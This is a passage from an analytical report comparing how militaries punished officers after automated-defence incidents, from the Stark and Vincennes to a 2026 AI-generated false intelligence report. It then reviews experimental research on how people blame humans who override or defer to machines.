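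| Chinese ship, 2026 | Officials checked an AI-assisted report and cancelled a boarding | 0 | None known, for the analyst or for those who stopped it |

Where the table gives no publicly known punishment, the service may still have acted in private.

### The *Stark*

In May 1987 the US frigate *Stark* was patrolling the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. The United States was not fighting Iraq, whose jets often crossed the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran. On the evening of the 17th, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the *Stark*.

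The ship carried a Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find and shoot down an incoming missile by itself when the crew sets it to automatic. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* reconstructs the attack. At about 9.08 pm the crew radioed a second warning to the pilot and put the Phalanx in standby. A lookout then reported a missile, but nobody passed the report to Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, the tactical action officer, who was running the ship's defence. The first missile hit at 9.09. The captain, Glenn Brindel, reached the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship, as the second missile was arriving.

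The crew seem to have put the gun in standby as part of a late attempt to get ready, not to shut it down in the middle of a crisis. The more important decision was Brindel's routine one to keep the Phalanx in manual. He told reporters he did this because in automatic it might fire on low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. His worry was reasonable, as the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American jet that was towing a practice target in 1996.

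The gun might not have saved the *Stark* anyway. It was at the stern, and the missiles came from nearer the bow, so the ship's structure may have blocked its fire. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the Navy's investigation, still concluded that the combat system as a whole could have defended the ship "if properly employed", as the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reported.

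Besides criticising the setting of one gun, Sharp found that Brindel had allowed the ship's overall readiness for air attack "to disintegrate" until his team could not defend the ship. Brindel blamed faulty radar. Sharp's board recommended courts-martial for both Brindel and Moncrief, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*.

Admiral Frank Kelso, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet, gave both men letters of reprimand instead of sending them to trial. He did this at an "admiral's mast", a hearing at which a senior officer imposes punishment without a court. Stars and Stripes (1987) reported that Kelso thought a court-martial was unlikely to uncover new facts. The Navy said both men had accepted responsibility and volunteered "significant personal sacrifice".

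Brindel asked to retire. He had been a captain only since January, and an officer then needed three years in that rank to retire in it, so he left as a commander. The Los Angeles Times' *Stark Capt. Reprimanded, Won't Be Court-Martialed* put his loss at more than $100,000 in lifetime retirement pay. Part of that loss came from when he was promoted, since a captain with four years in the rank might have retired in it after the same attack. Moncrief resigned after about eight years' service, too few for a pension.

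Before the attack the Navy had considered Brindel a rising officer. It had already chosen his next post, on a testing staff in Norfolk, and named his successor on the *Stark*, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). The successor was due to take command a few weeks after the attack. Brindel later complained in an interview that the investigation had not gone "high enough", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brindel Quoted*. Kelso settled the two officers' cases in late July. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the defence secretary his own endorsement of the U.S. Navy's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Attack on the USS Stark* (1987) on 3 September, too late for his view of the evidence to help either man.

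### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, less than fourteen months later, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the same gulf. The ship had Aegis, then the Navy's most advanced air-defence system, which tracks aircraft by radar and helps the crew assign missiles to them. Captain Will Rogers was fighting Iranian gunboats when his crew told him that an Iranian F-14 fighter had taken off from Bandar Abbas and was heading towards the ship.

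An officer had told a sailor to check the timetable for a scheduled airliner, but the sailor found none, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the timetable spanned two time zones. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* adds that one of the ship's guns jammed at about the same time, and that Rogers turned the ship so sharply to aim another that loose objects flew across the room.

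The ship's recordings differ from what Rogers heard. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, they show an aircraft climbing steadily on a nearly constant heading and transmitting a code that civilian aircraft use. Crew members reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14s, but none of the recorders had picked it up. The crew of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, identified the plane as non-hostile seconds before the *Vincennes* fired.

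Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly, and switching the system off would have left the crew with less information, so the *Vincennes* was not a missed shutdown. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported, before the investigation was public, that the leaked findings blamed the operators and not the system. But the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had announced changes to the screens that showed information about approaching aircraft, which suggests that the design had made the crew's mistake easier.

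Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators recommended only one penalty, a letter of censure for Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig, who coordinated the ship's air defences. The letter would not have gone into his personnel file. On 19 August, Carlucci approved the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) and told the head of Central Command to withdraw the censure. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* quoted him as explaining that after so much publicity "there is no such thing as a non-punitive letter".

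Rogers kept his command until the normal end of his tour and then took charge of a tactical training group in San Diego, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rogers Steps Down as Vincennes Skipper*. He also received the Legion of Merit for his time in command, and Lustig received commendation medals. The Washington Post (1990) reported that their citations did not mention the airliner. The medals were probably the routine honours that senior officers receive at the end of a tour, given as usual despite the deaths of 290 people, although critics have often treated them as a reward for the shootdown.

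### Why the two captains fared so differently

Brindel and Rogers both served in the Navy in the Gulf, and each lost control of events within minutes. In both cases, investigators thought the equipment was broadly sound and people had used it badly. The Navy did not punish the admirals above either man. A board considered action against Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the *Vincennes*'s task force, but rejected it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *1 Vincennes Officer May Be Disciplined in Disaster*.

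The best justification for treating them differently is how careful each had been. Sharp described a crew that had grown slack over time under a captain who was responsible for its training. Carlucci and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that combat stress, not negligence, caused the mistakes on the *Vincennes*. If both descriptions are right, Brindel deserved the harsher treatment even though his error killed far fewer people.

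The descriptions may reflect what the Navy wanted from its captains. After the *Stark*, the Pentagon rewrote the rules for ships in the Gulf to stress that a captain need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. Rogers acted in the spirit of that change. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports the official conclusion that, on the information he had, he "did what his nation expected of him". Punishing him severely would have given every other captain in the Gulf reason to think they could not rely on the new rules.

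The identity of the dead probably mattered too. Those killed on the *Stark* were American sailors, whose families could press Congress and the Navy for an explanation. Most of the passengers on Flight 655 were Iranian, and Washington was close to open war with Iran. Carlucci and Crowe put much of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly towards a battle. But having a foreign government to blame does not fully explain the leniency, because Brindel lost his career even though Iraq had fired the missiles at the *Stark* and apologised.

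Carlucci's reason for sparing Lustig is harder to defend as a general principle. Kelso reprimanded Moncrief even though the *Stark* attack was also front-page news, which made the letter at least as damaging as one to Lustig would have been.

Like Brindel, the captain who put his battery in standby had a working defence that was not ready to fire when an enemy missile killed Americans. But the *Stark* investigators condemned a long decline in readiness, while the battery captain had a trained crew, two specific warning signs and a record of telling his headquarters. His lawyer could therefore argue that the *Stark* is a poor precedent, though his superiors might still focus first on the deaths of eleven soldiers.

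### Whether leaving defences off is punished more than firing wrongly

Officers who knew only these two cases could reasonably conclude that it is safer to shoot. Other American incidents give that conclusion some support.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The battery's crew, who believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. A British board of inquiry found several causes, including the software's criteria for classifying missiles, the crew's training, the battery's poor links to other units and a probable fault in the jet's identification equipment. Patriot units seem to have responded by keeping launchers in standby mode.

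Ten days later a Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer's order to take launchers off standby led to the death of the US Navy F-18's pilot. The public record does not show that the Army punished either crew. Nor does it show that anyone suffered for the precautionary standby, although it weakened the defences of troops who expected missile attacks. The likely reason is that the standby followed a fatal error that everyone could see, and that commanders ordered it for many units at once. The colonel who suspends one tool on her own judgement could point to neither a visible fatal error nor a wider order.

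The most recent American case involved the cruiser *Gettysburg*. On 22 December 2024, a week after entering the Red Sea, it mistook two F-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* for Houthi anti-ship missiles. It shot one down, and both aviators ejected safely. The ship fired a second missile that passed within feet of the other jet, and targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire on it.

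The Navy had known for months about "significant degradation", identified early in the deployment, in the system that lets the *Gettysburg* share tracks, identify aircraft and coordinate weapons with other units, according to Recently Heard's *Navy Warship Fired On US Fighter Jets Mistaken For Enemy Missiles*, which reproduces a Business Insider report. Investigators judged the decisions to shoot "wrong" given all the information available to the captain. They also found that he had little awareness of the situation, that his team could not help him regain it, and that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had constrained him. Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, likewise blames a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

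This case comes closer to a missed shutdown than the *Vincennes* does, because officials above the captain could have limited the ship's air-defence role until engineers had finished repairs. Public accounts of the investigation do not show that any of these officials lost their post for letting the ship continue in that role. It is also not publicly known whether the Navy disciplined the captain.

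The Navy can act much faster. On 11 February 2026 the destroyer *Truxtun* collided with a supply ship in the Caribbean, and two sailors suffered minor injuries. Ceder (2026), in *Navy fires commanding officer of USS Truxtun following collision with supply ship*, reports that an admiral relieved the destroyer's captain, Commander James Koffi, within two weeks, while the investigation was still going on. The announcement gave no reason beyond a loss of confidence, so other concerns may have contributed. But navies have centuries-old customs for dealing with captains after collisions, and these are more settled than any for captains misled by their computers.

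The claim looks much weaker outside the United States. On 14 July 2006 a Hezbollah missile struck the Israeli corvette *Hanit* off Beirut and killed four sailors. Israeli intelligence had not expected Hezbollah to have such a weapon. According to Israeli press accounts, the ship's automatic missile defences were off, an officer had disabled equipment without telling the captain, and the crew were worried about hitting Israeli aircraft nearby. The *Hanit* may therefore be the closest case here to an order to switch off a working defence. The navy disciplined several officers internally, including the captain, but there was no publicly known criminal trial. That was fairly lenient compared with the *Stark* case, where a board had at least recommended courts-martial.

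The clearest counterexample is Ukraine International Airlines flight 752. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down the airliner just after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The crew had not properly realigned their Tor missile battery after recently moving it, so its bearings were off by 107 degrees. According to Iran's accident report, this made the airliner leaving the city look like a target approaching it. The operator tried to reach his headquarters, got no answer and fired.

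Iran denied responsibility for three days. In April 2023 a military court in Tehran convicted ten people, sentencing the commander of the battery to thirteen years in prison and the others to between one and three. No American officer in these cases was sentenced to prison. Iran's armed forces had left a faulty system on and fired wrongly, and they punished the error far more heavily than the US Navy punished Brindel.

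The example is enough to disprove a universal rule, but it has weaknesses. The court sat in private, and relatives of the victims rejected the trial as an attempt to protect senior commanders, who had left the airspace open to civilian flights on a night when they expected an American attack. The operator's guilt also did not rest only on his mistake about the target, since Iranian officials said he had fired without the required permission. A crew that had waited for a reply could have made the same mistake about the aircraft without breaking an order.

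Whether an officer obeyed orders may therefore predict what happened to him better than whether he fired. Rogers had authority to fire and had recently been told not to hesitate. The Iranian operator did not have permission to fire. Brindel is not reported to have broken any order to keep the Phalanx in automatic, but Sharp thought he had failed in a captain's basic duty to keep his ship ready.

Another possibility is that armed forces punish errors that kill their own people. That fits the *Stark*, the *Hanit* and flight 752, many of whose passengers were Iranian, as well as the leniency after the *Vincennes*. The F-18 case is an exception, because an American battery killed an American pilot and no punishment is publicly known. With so few cases, one exception leaves the question open.

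### People who disbelieved a machine and were right

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a missile-warning centre south of Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. A new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radar showed nothing. Investigators traced the error to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

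Petrov said the Soviet army reprimanded him for leaving the operational log incomplete, though many retellings hold that it punished him for disobeying the computer. By his account, a general at first praised him and promised a reward. Investigators then asked why he had not filled in the log during the alarm, and he answered that he had been holding a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. He believed that his superiors did not want to honour him because an award would have drawn attention to the failures of the people who had built the system. He left the army not long afterwards, but he denied that it had forced him out.

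The episode shows that a correct decision can bring trouble over paperwork when it embarrasses more powerful people, though the main evidence for that motive is Petrov's own belief, and the log really was incomplete. It does not show that Soviet officers were punished for doubting a machine. Petrov also left the satellites and computers running and told his superiors not to trust the output, so his case did not involve a shutdown. The colonel could likewise tell her superiors not to trust her doubled target list. This would carry less legal risk than suspending the tool, but it would work only if somebody above her acted on the warning.

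A similar decision in 2026 involved modern AI. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed it in September in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the Iran war that spring, an intelligence report circulated in the US military with a warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Four people familiar with the episode told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board it and that aircraft were already in the air.

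The report was wrong because a chatbot had misidentified the ship's cargo. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, and it combined public information with classified intercepts. According to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026), the analyst then used AI again to write up the result as a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it more convincing. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that commanders treated the report as accurate.

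Shortly before the operation was to begin, someone checked the underlying intelligence and found that it did not support the conclusion. The military called off the boarding, and the ship sailed on. Most accounts of CNN's story credit unnamed "officials" with the discovery. Arab48's *هلوسة الذكاء الاصطناعي كادت أن تتسبّب بتحرّك أميركي ضدّ سفينة صينية* (2026), an Arabic summary, credits experienced analysts, which is plausible but second-hand. The published accounts do not establish who asked for the check, what made that person suspicious or who gave the order to stop.

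The unidentified person had an important advantage over Petrov and the colonel, because anyone with the right clearance could compare the report with the intelligence behind it and show that the two did not match. Petrov had to wait to see that no missiles arrived, and the colonel would have to wait for technicians. A person who can prove the machine wrong before the delay harms anyone is much less likely to be blamed for it.

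The public consequences have so far concerned institutions. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked Hegseth and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, their letter also cited press reports that a targeting platform had used outdated map data in the Minab strike. Those reports conflict with the account Albergotti's sources gave. The senators asked whether the department had put speed ahead of safeguards, but the quoted parts of the letter include no question about what happened to the people who had stopped the boarding.

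Nobody is reported to have punished the analyst or commended the reviewers. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, one of CNN's sources said that such errors had happened before. Other people may therefore have caught similar mistakes without outsiders hearing of it. It is unclear whether anyone suspended the chatbot afterwards. If the officials cancelled the operation and left the chatbot in use, they corrected one answer but did not order the kind of shutdown that matters to the colonel.

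### How far the cases can be trusted

Nine incidents over more than forty years are too few for a reliable estimate of how armed forces treat either error. They are also famous, mostly because people died, a superpower was embarrassed or a war nearly began. Fame affects how officers are treated as well as which cases get studied. Carlucci withdrew Lustig's censure partly because of publicity, and publicity may have pushed Iran towards a trial. An officer whose mistake was never known outside his brigade might be treated much better or much worse.

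Comparing these cases directly is risky. The Soviet reprimand, the Israeli internal reprimand and the Iranian prison sentence came from different legal systems, and Iran and the Soviet Union had strong reasons to control what the public learned. The Petrov incident stayed secret until the 1990s. The American investigations are far more detailed, but the published versions omit names and material that the government considers sensitive.

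The public record of American officers' careers is also becoming less complete. The Navy relieved the captain of the destroyer *Michael Murphy*, Commander Caitlin Cunningham, on 27 September 2026, after her ship had fought off Iranian drones and missiles. It did not disclose this until USNI News reported it on 12 November, and the only reason it gave was a loss of confidence, according to IBTimes UK's *USS Michael Murphy Commander Quietly Relieved Mid-Deployment* (2026). In October it removed three leaders of the submarine *South Dakota*, again without an announcement. No public information links either decision to an automated weapon. But if the Navy relieved an officer for switching one off, the public might not learn of the relief, let alone the reason.

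Another difficulty is that none of the nine cases closely matches that of a commander who sees warning signs, suspects the software and has time to stop it. In most of them, the officer was not deciding whether a system was faulty. Aegis worked on the *Vincennes*, and the *Stark*'s gun was unready for reasons unrelated to a malfunction. Among the weapons, only the Patriots, the Tor battery and the *Gettysburg*'s systems had serious faults and stayed in use, and the Tor crew did not know about theirs. The Soviet satellite system was also faulty, but Petrov's job was to judge its warning, not to decide whether to keep it running.

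The largest gap in the record concerns officers who were right to hold back. The third aircraft near the *Gettysburg* entered the record because investigators were already studying the two that the ship had fired on. The Chinese ship became news because four people talked to CNN. Brindel had presumably kept his Phalanx in manual on many earlier nights, and on one of them a friendly aircraft may have flown low past the *Stark* and landed safely. If so, his caution saved its crew, and neither he nor the Navy would have had any reason to record it.

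## How people assign blame for overriding a machine

The *Stark* and *Vincennes* incidents differed in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference decided how the Navy treated the two captains. An experimenter can change only one detail of a story, such as whether a man switched a machine off or left it on, and compare how much people blame him in each version. No known experiment does this with an officer and a military AI system. The closest ones involve cars, drone strikes, surgery, bail and bank loans, and their results conflict in places.

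### Outcomes and omissions

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out rather than by what the person knew when making it. A captain who puts his battery in standby at 10.00 makes the same decision whether or not a missile arrives at 10.40, but people tend to judge him more harshly if one does.

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in 1988, in five studies with university students. In one scenario, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. The students thought worse of the decision if the man died, although they had all the information the physician had. Those who were asked said that outcomes should not affect their ratings.

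In some of the studies, which used gambles, the students also learned how the rejected option would have turned out. They rated the gambler's thinking more highly if that option would have gone badly. Similarly, people will probably think the colonel who suspended her targeting tool reasoned well if technicians show that it was about to list a clinic as a target. She gets no such credit for the same reasoning if nobody tests the tool.

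Outcome bias counts against the captain in both versions of his story, since eleven soldiers die in one and 160 passengers in the other. A second bias seems to favour leaving the battery on. In 1991 Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Baron described a tennis player who wants his opponent to fall ill before a match. In one version he recommends a salad dressing that he knows the opponent is allergic to. In the other, the opponent orders it himself and the player says nothing. Many participants judged the recommendation worse than the silence, even though both had the same motive and result. They tended to say that the silence had not caused the illness.

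This finding predicts more blame for a needless shutdown, because switching a battery off is an act and leaving it on is an omission. Two studies give reason to doubt that prediction. Jonathan Haidt and Baron reported in 1996 that the gap narrows when someone's role makes them responsible for others, and the captain is responsible for everyone under his battery's protection. Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues found in 2002 that past failures can reverse a similar effect. People in their study expected a football coach whose team had been losing to feel more regret if he left the team unchanged and lost again than if he changed it and lost. That study measured regret, not blame, but two false identifications in one evening are a similar record of failure.

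What counts as an omission also depends on what is normal. If a battery were usually left in standby overnight, people might see leaving it there as the omission and switching it to automatic mode as the act.

### Taking over from a car

Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) come closest to testing both of the captain's errors. They described cars with a main driver and a backup driver, whose job was to watch and step in if the main driver made a mistake. A car that drives itself while a person watches resembles a battery in automatic mode.

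In one story the machine correctly stays in its lane, and the human backup takes over and swerves into a pedestrian. In the other, the machine wrongly stays on course towards a pedestrian and the human does nothing. One person dies in each. Participants rated on 100-point scales how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death. The first study had 786 American participants recruited online. The second had 779, about half of whom read about cars with shared control. An earlier draft, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, gives the average ratings, which combine blame and causal responsibility:

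| Story | Driver | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human wrongly takes over | Human | 86.9 | 83.1 |
| Human wrongly takes over | Machine, which was right | 16.2 | 22.1 |
| Human fails to take over | Human | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| Human fails to take over | Machine, which was wrong | 57.2 | 59.5 |

The human who wrongly took over was rated 13 or 14 points worse than the one who failed to take over. The researchers did not test this difference, but the margins of error do not overlap in either study.

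Part of the difference may be that the second human shared the blame with a faulty machine, while the first had nobody to share it with. But most of it may reflect the harsher view people take of harmful acts. The second study also included an ordinary car with only a human driver. Participants gave that driver 84.5 for swerving into a pedestrian and 75.7 for failing to swerve away from one, a gap of about nine points with no machine involved.

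These numbers are unfavourable to an officer who orders a needless shutdown, but his position differs from the driver's in two ways that should help him. First, the captain had seen two errors, whereas the driver has no stated reason to distrust the car. Participants might well be kinder to a driver who took over if they learned that the car had twice steered towards pedestrians that evening. Second, the driver kills the pedestrian directly, whereas the captain removed a defence and an enemy then fired the missile.

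Awad and colleagues focused more on how people divide blame when the human and the machine both make a mistake. In the first two studies, people gave the human about 17 points more blame than the machine. The gap was about 11 points when 375 people read the story as a realistic newspaper article. It fell to 2.6 points in the best sample, a nationally representative group of 2,000 Americans, although most demographic groups still blamed the human more. The researchers did not show that sample the story of the wrongful takeover, so the figures that look worst for the captain come only from online volunteers.

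### Cancelling a strike

The military experiments closest to a shutdown are the three survey studies in *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2019). Participants were told about a planned missile strike on a terrorist compound. Launching the missile would risk a child's life, but cancelling the strike would risk a terrorist attack. Depending on the version, the decision was made by a human drone pilot, an AI system or an autonomous drone.

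More than 80 per cent of participants said that the missile should be launched, whoever was deciding. They blamed the human pilot more for cancelling than for launching, but did not show the same pattern when blaming the machines. Malle and his colleagues think this is because people see a pilot as part of a chain of command, which gives him a justification for carrying out a strike, and are less inclined to see a machine that way. Only 72 per cent of participants were comfortable judging the AI, and 51 per cent the drone, and the comparisons are based on those people's answers.

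People blamed the pilot more for holding back than for launching the missile, even though launching is the more active choice, so a simple preference for omissions does not explain the result. His superiors' wishes seem to have mattered more than whether he acted. The contrast between Flight 752 and the *Vincennes* suggests the same.

The pilot's case is also easier to judge than the captain's, because everyone in the story knows that the child and the terrorists are there, whereas the captain had to decide whether his screen was accurate. A person who cancels a strike because he doubts the target might get more sympathy than one who cancels to spare a child he can see. Malle and Scheutz later summarised their research in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (2021). They report that people apply the same standards to human and artificial agents when asked what each should do, but blame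 them differently afterwards.

### Having a switch and not using it

A manual mode may make people blame an officer more for an AI system's mistakes, even though he might hope that being able to take control at any time protects him. The evidence comes from Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (2024).

In one experiment described in *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024), 136 Norwegians read about a person who buys a fully autonomous car in 2035. The car is safer than a human driver, but it swerves into another car and badly hurts both drivers. Half the participants learned that the car had a manual mode, which the owner had chosen not to use. On seven-point scales, they rated the owner more responsible and more deserving of criticism and punishment than did those who read about a car without one. The same pattern appeared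 in scenarios about a surgical robot that cut an artery, software that missed a tumour on an X-ray and an investment program that lost a widow's fortune.

A further experiment with 454 Americans helps to explain the result. In its scenario, a self-driving car injured a child, and some participants were told that the AI made fewer errors than people do. Participants still blamed the human more when the car had a manual mode. They saw him as more of a cause of the accident and found it easier to imagine how he might have prevented it. Yet according to what some of them had been told about the AI, he would have been more likely to cause an accident if he had been driving.

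In the airliner version of his story, the captain would face the same reaction. He could have ended the danger with one order, and people could very easily imagine him giving it. They might find it harder to imagine a missile getting through while the battery was off. But these participants considered the manufacturer more liable than the human operator in every setting, though less so when there was a manual mode.

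The experiments all concern people who left the machine running. They do not show how people would judge an owner who took over from a car that was driving safely and crashed it, so they cannot establish that a missed shutdown attracts more blame than a needless one. They suggest that giving an officer the power to shut a system down exposes him to more blame, even if he never uses it.

*Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) adds that people blame each party according to its apparent duty and ability to prevent the harm. In the paper's first study, people blamed an AI less for a wrong decision when it was more transparent about how it worked. The status displays that the HALO Act would require would help the captain spot a fault in time. If the same is true of weapons, however, the displays could also increase the blame he receives for missing a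 fault, because he could no longer say that he had no way of knowing.

### Rejecting a machine's advice

The colonel's tool only gives advice, so her position is closer to that of a doctor who uses AI to choose a treatment. In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked a representative sample of 2,000 American adults to judge such a doctor's decision as if they were jurors. In the scenarios, the AI recommended either standard or unusual care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed.

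When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if he followed the advice. When it recommended something unusual, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care gained no similar advantage. People seem to have given credit both for following normal practice and for following the AI, so a doctor who could do only one was judged much the same whichever he chose.

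A target list twice its usual length is an unusual recommendation. This evidence suggests that rejecting it would neither help nor hurt the colonel much, as long as people saw working by hand as normal. That may be changing. Once almost every headquarters plans with a tool like Maven, suspending it could look like a departure from normal practice, and the colonel would then be like the doctor who rejects standard care. Her decision to suspend the tool also goes further than the doctor's, because he turned down one recommendation and kept using the software.

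Studies of judges are less consistent. Judges in many American courts see a computer's estimate of how risky it would be to release a defendant. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested the worry that people punish a judge who departs from the algorithm. It reported two experiments with three representative US samples, both preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to their predictions and methods in advance. The results did not support the predicted blame effects.

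Real judges seem to act as though overriding a recommendation exposes them to more blame. The economist Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where the way courts used recommendations changed while the risk predictions stayed the same. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient bail about 50 per cent more likely. Her explanation is that a mistake harms a judge less when it matches the recommendation, because the recommendation gives the judge "cover".

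Both findings can be right. The public may not care whether a judge followed the software, while a newspaper or an election opponent does. Or the judges may be wrong about the danger. A colonel's superiors are a much smaller and better-informed audience than the public, and neither study shows how they would react.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes cases in which the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame instead protects the reputation of the technology and of the company or institution behind it.

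One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought it had closed because of a control-room light that showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut back the flow because their instruments suggested that the reactor had too much water. Part of the core melted. The accident was very costly, and it resembles a needless shutdown because the operators had overridden a safety system that was working. But the people who designed the light and the training had led them towards the error.

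Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but years of automated flight had given them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. A battery crew that switched to manual watch after its AI system was shut down could also be out of practice.

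Some experiments support Elish. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either a human or an AI partner. Something went wrong, such as discrimination against qualified applicants, and the story did not make clear which partner was at fault. Participants held the employee more responsible when the partner was an AI, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, a small to fairly large difference (0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations). They did so even when they had to imagine being the employee. Apparently they saw the AI as less free to choose and therefore assigned more responsibility to the human. The studies were not preregistered, and all four used bank loans.

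Other experiments point the other way. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three experiments with a representative sample of Americans. Participants who read about a drone attack that mistakenly killed civilians blamed the operator less when the machine was more autonomous. A smaller study of 164 people, described in the World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019), found that people usually blamed the human for a workplace accident if the human was operating the robot, but were likely to blame the robot if they believed it was autonomous. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, asked 628 people to judge humans and machines that acted independently of each other in driving, medical and military decisions. In the first two of their three studies, people blamed whichever one had broken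 a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine.

Much of the disagreement disappears if people blame a human according to how much control they think he had. They blame a drone operator less when the drone is highly autonomous because they think he has little control over it, and they blame a car owner more when the car has a manual mode because they think he has more. A moral crumple zone would then form wherever people overestimate how much control someone had. Official language may encourage this. For example, the HALO Act's wording about the designated commander could lead people to blame her for a missile she had no time to stop.

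An off switch gives an officer real control over whether the system runs, so Elish's description fits him less well than it fits someone who can only watch. But the switch helps little if he cannot tell whether the machine is wrong. If the airliner had been the software's first error and the captain had had ten seconds to act, a switch would have given him almost no chance to prevent the deaths, but it would still have made him look as if he could have prevented them.

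The clearest real example is the self-driving Uber test car that hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The test driver was supposed to watch the road and brake if necessary, but she had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators listed her inattention first among the causes and also criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

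She deserved some of the blame, because she had a brake pedal and a clear duty to use it. But the company that had designed the car, disabled a safeguard and left her alone with a dull monitoring task faced no criminal charge. A person who is partly at fault can therefore receive much more than her share of the blame. The same could happen to the captain if three other batteries had reported the fault and nobody had told him.

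In the needless shutdown, the software was sound, so the captain could not be blamed for a machine error, but he may still be blamed for other people's errors. Someone had let two transport planes fly with broken transponders, and someone had designed a screen that labelled them as missiles without showing how uncertain the label was. An investigator who asked only who had turned the launchers off would overlook those people, much as the designers at Three Mile Island were overlooked.

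### From survey participants to boards and senators

Some of these effects should weaken when a general reads an investigation into the captain. Participants in the experiments read a few sentences about a stranger and moved a slider, whereas the general has the radar logs, a legal adviser and the captain's reply, and knows that the decision could end a career. Participants assigned the bank employee extra responsibility partly because nobody knew who had made the mistake, which a good investigator would find out.

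Outcome bias seems to persist even among experts. In 1991 Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review cases in which a patient had been injured. The reviewers saw either a version in which the injury was temporary or one in which it was permanent, with the same care in both. The share who rated the care as appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. The reviewers were judging their own kind of work from a case file, which is close to what an officer does on an investigation or a board.

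Warning people about hindsight may not stop it from affecting their judgement. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked people whether a city should have paid for a precaution against flooding. Of those asked before any flood, 24 per cent thought the precaution was worth taking. Of those told that a flood had happened, 57 per cent thought the city had been negligent not to take it. Telling participants about the danger of hindsight made no reliable difference. A board reviewing the airliner case could likewise conclude that the danger had been obvious at ten o'clock, and a board reviewing the case of the eleven soldiers could decide that everyone should have expected a missile.

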